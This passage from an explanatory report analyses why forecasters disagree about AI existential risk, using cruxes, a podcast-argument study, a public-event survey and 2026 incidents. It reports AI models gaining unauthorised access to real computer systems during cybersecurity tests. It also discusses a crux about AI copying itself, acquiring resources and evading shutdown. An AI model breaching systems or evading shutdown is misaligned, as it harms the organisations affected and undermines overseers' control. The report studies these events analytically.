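Today's credence is therefore an average of the credences a person might hold later. Someone at 0.1% can consistently give at most a 10% chance to later reaching 1% or higher, because 10% of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. A sceptic who thinks the next seven years will probably bring alarming evidence should already be worried.

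If two people disagreed about what will happen by 2100, a perfect crux would reduce their dispute to what will happen by 2030. In an imaginary example from Rosenberg and colleagues, two people agree that a catastrophe is 90% likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't, and they disagree only about whether it will. The table compares this example with the question that did most to bring the real groups together, whether METR or a similar evaluation group would conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown.

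| | Chance of the event by 2030 | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imaginary crux: person at 1% | 1% | 90% | 0.1% |
| Imaginary crux: person at 40% | 44% | 90% | 0.7% |
| METR finding: median sceptic | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| METR finding: median concerned participant | 25% | 25% | 23% |

In the imaginary case, either answer would leave the two people close together. In the real one, the groups disagreed about how likely the METR finding was, but they would still disagree about catastrophe after learning the answer. For a typical pair with one person from each group, the answer would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. A positive finding would bring the groups closer when the gap is measured in bits, leaving their medians at 1% and 25%, which are 5 bits apart instead of 8.4. The average effect is small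 mainly because the sceptics thought a positive finding very unlikely.

Some popular topics were not cruxes. The median person in both groups would not change their view of the risk if the American economy grew by an average of 4% a year to 2030, or if the US government required companies to test AI before deploying it. The same was true of four peer-reviewed demonstrations of AI systems adopting the instrumental goals that Bostrom described. Even a worrying event can't change someone's mind much if they already expect it. One concerned participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, and a sceptic had already read a paper that claimed one.

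For each group, the most informative event before 2030 was a change of mind among its own peers. If the tournament's median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by AI at 5% or more, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1%. If three of five named alignment researchers, who try to give AI systems the goals their developers intend, halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Following peers in this way could be reasonable rather than conformist, because if careful people you trust all change their minds, they have probably seen good evidence. But it can also make a group slow to change its view, because each member may be waiting for the others.

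These conditional forecasts deserve some caution because there were only 22 participants, who spent about ten minutes on most questions. The organisers also didn't ask what would happen if several of the events occurred together.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including extinction, the death of half of humanity because of misaligned AI, and a collapse in human wellbeing. The median sceptic gave at least one of these disasters a 30% chance and the median concerned participant 40%, a difference of 0.6 bits. The question changed both the period and the outcomes, so it is unclear from these figures which change mattered more.

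Part of the disagreement was clearly about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But they differed on when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. One sceptic said their view of the risk would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

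Most of these sceptics thought it would take centuries to go from very capable AI to AI in control, which would give people time to adapt. They weren't claiming that powerful AI is harmless. Their expectation of a long delay is easier to investigate than a general feeling that doom is implausible, but the project produced only a preliminary account of the reasons for it.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to starting assumptions that aren't specific to AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinctions that often followed the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as those of large mammals after humans reached new continents. These two kinds of reference class gave very different priors earlier in this report, and the groups still hadn't agreed on one after eight weeks of discussion.

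The two groups also differed in how much they trusted multi-step theoretical arguments. In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader suspected the concerned group of special pleading unless it also trusts such arguments on other subjects. Another thought the difference might be a side effect of the position each group was defending. A sceptic can point to a long record without any AI catastrophe, but someone who expects the future to break with that record has to explain why, usually in several steps.

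The first reader accepted this but thought it didn't help the concerned group much, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade people with an excellent forecasting record. That is a reasonable point about the argument's strength for those forecasters, but the point would be stronger if they had been hearing the argument for the first time. They came from a tournament in which they had already discussed AI risk for months.

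### Same facts, different forecasts

A study of podcast interviews suggests that public debate about AI has a similar structure. In *Why They Disagree* (revised September 2026), Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong used a group of language models to extract guests' arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast. The models classified each premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgement.

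The interviews contained 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The models compared each pessimistic conclusion with each optimistic one by a different speaker and classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory. The figure was 37% for arguments about jobs and 26% for those about human relationships. On existential risk, the speakers disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and rarely about current facts.

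LeCun and Yampolskiy, who were at opposite ends of the range of P(doom) at the start, both consider human extinction unacceptable and largely agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people can recover from its failures. LeCun expects AI to develop gradually and thinks people will invent countermeasures as they go, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks that controlling a superintelligence forever is like building a perpetual motion machine, and that nobody gets a second chance after an existential mistake.

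This supports part of the argument that AI's record can't settle the dispute, since more facts of the same kind won't reconcile two people who already agree on the facts and still reach opposite conclusions. It also makes the dispute look easier to resolve than a clash of values, because researchers can check forecasts against events and test some causal claims. The claim about recovery is the hardest to test, because people can recover from many small failures and still not know whether they would recover from a failure by a much more capable system.

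The study found that the two sides' arguments differed only slightly in length. Across all topics, pessimistic conclusions had an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones 5.47. What people said on the podcast shows little sign that worried people rely on much longer chains of reasoning, as the 2023 project might suggest they do.

The method has limits. The guests of one podcast aren't a sample of experts, and people's public arguments may not be the reasons for their beliefs. The models also had to supply at least one unstated premise for 76% of the conclusions. Two human coders checked the extracted arguments for a sample of thirty speakers.

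### An evening at Harvard

Debate can change the views of people who are new to the subject. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the critic of Carlsmith's estimate, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The talk lasted 13 minutes and was followed by a 35-minute conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and 13 minutes of audience questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

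Of about 180 people who attended, 89 completed both surveys. The average probability they gave to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, which multiplies the odds by 1.3. The first column of the table shows how much people said they already knew about the arguments. The table omits one person who had known nothing.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
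| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is roughly consistent with Bayes' rule, since the arguments were new evidence only to people who hadn't heard them. It would also happen if newcomers were easier to sway, and the survey can't separate the two explanations. The fall among self-described experts comes from only two people. If each had been equally likely to move up or down, there would have been a one in four chance that both moved down.

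The event didn't bring the audience together. Before it, people's estimates weren't significantly related to how much they knew about the subject. Afterwards, those who had known less gave higher estimates than those who had known more. Newcomers also became more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after about an hour of discussion.

There are several reasons not to read much into the size of the shift. Soares gave the talk and also analysed the results, with Kestin. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt that a higher answer was expected of them, though the survey was anonymous. The survey had no comparison group and no follow-up weeks later. Respondents also had to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, which leaves out the public response that had reassured several participants in the 2023 project.

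Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift. This measures the evidence that the event changed people's answers, not that AI is dangerous. The ratio compares an even split between rises and falls with whatever split fits the data best, so it has the weakness that Mayo found in hypotheses chosen after turning over the card. Still, 29 people moved up and only 6 moved down, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

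### The incidents of 2026

The sceptics in the 2023 project said that theoretical arguments didn't persuade them but that demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would. Three years later, AI companies began to report incidents that resemble such demonstrations.

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic said that some of its most powerful models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports the company's explanation that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports three affected organisations. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case, from January, in which an early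 version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another party's system. According to SecurityWeek, the company's first review had missed the relevant records, and it found them in August while preparing material for METR's investigation.

OpenAI reported a similar problem in August, when it said that an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal tests. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company responded by tightening its controls, beginning to rewrite its safety rules and pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results.

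Anthropic responded similarly. According to the OECD entry, it paused AI training, strengthened its security procedures and made organisational changes to prevent further breaches.

A sceptic can attribute all this to human error. In a cybersecurity test, the model is usually supposed to break into something, and someone had failed to isolate the test from the real world. The companies then found the problem, disclosed it and changed their procedures. That fits the sceptics' argument in 2023 that people would notice dangers early and respond with reasonably good safeguards.

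A concerned reader can point out that the models got out at all, that the January case went unnoticed for months, and that even a deliberate search missed some of the records. To that reader, the companies were lucky that the systems weren't more capable, and the new controls are evidence that the old ones had failed.

Misconfigured tests would explain how the models could reach real systems, but not whether they would have stopped if they had known the systems were real. If a model believed it was still in an exercise, its behaviour is little evidence of what it would do outside one. It would be more worrying if a model got round a restriction it had recognised, and that would be harder to blame on human error.

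None of these incidents meets the 2023 crux, which required METR or a similar group to conclude that AI systems could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a test. Breaking into a computer might be a step towards all three, but the sceptics had said only that the complete finding would move their estimate to 1%.

How much the incidents should change anyone's estimate also depends on how surprising they were. Suppose Alice and Bob think breaches like these were 90% likely in 2026 if AGI will cause a catastrophe, and 70% likely if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 1.3, which raises Alice's probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.13% and Bob's from 20% to 24%. Professional software testers might well have expected a few such breaches in either case, so their ratio would be even closer to 1.

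### Whether anyone changed their mind

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is the best source for studying changes of mind because the Institute has asked it some questions more than once. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 more than experts did, which cut the difference between the two groups' averages on the ten-point scale from 0.36 to 0.17. In the spring survey, assuming AGI arrives this century, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert expected it in 2050.

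That is convergence between the two types of forecaster who disagreed so much in 2022, and it happened as AI improved, without an organised debate. But they converged on the size of AI's effects, which could be good or bad. 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States to be positive over the next 20 years. Individual answers were fairly stable, with 74% of the experts and superforecasters who answered both times staying within one point of their earlier forecast.

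The panel can't yet show how anyone reacted to the incidents, because the Forecasting Research Institute collected its forecasts of AI catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026, seven weeks before Anthropic's first disclosure. The forecasters already disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a very large one, a question the incidents bear on. Repeating the survey could show whether the incidents changed their views. Going back to the 22 participants from 2023 would be a more direct check, because they wrote down in advance what would change their minds.

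The 2022 tournament has more questions due to resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast by a ratio of 9, or 3.2 bits, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by a ratio of only 1.09, or about an eighth of a bit.
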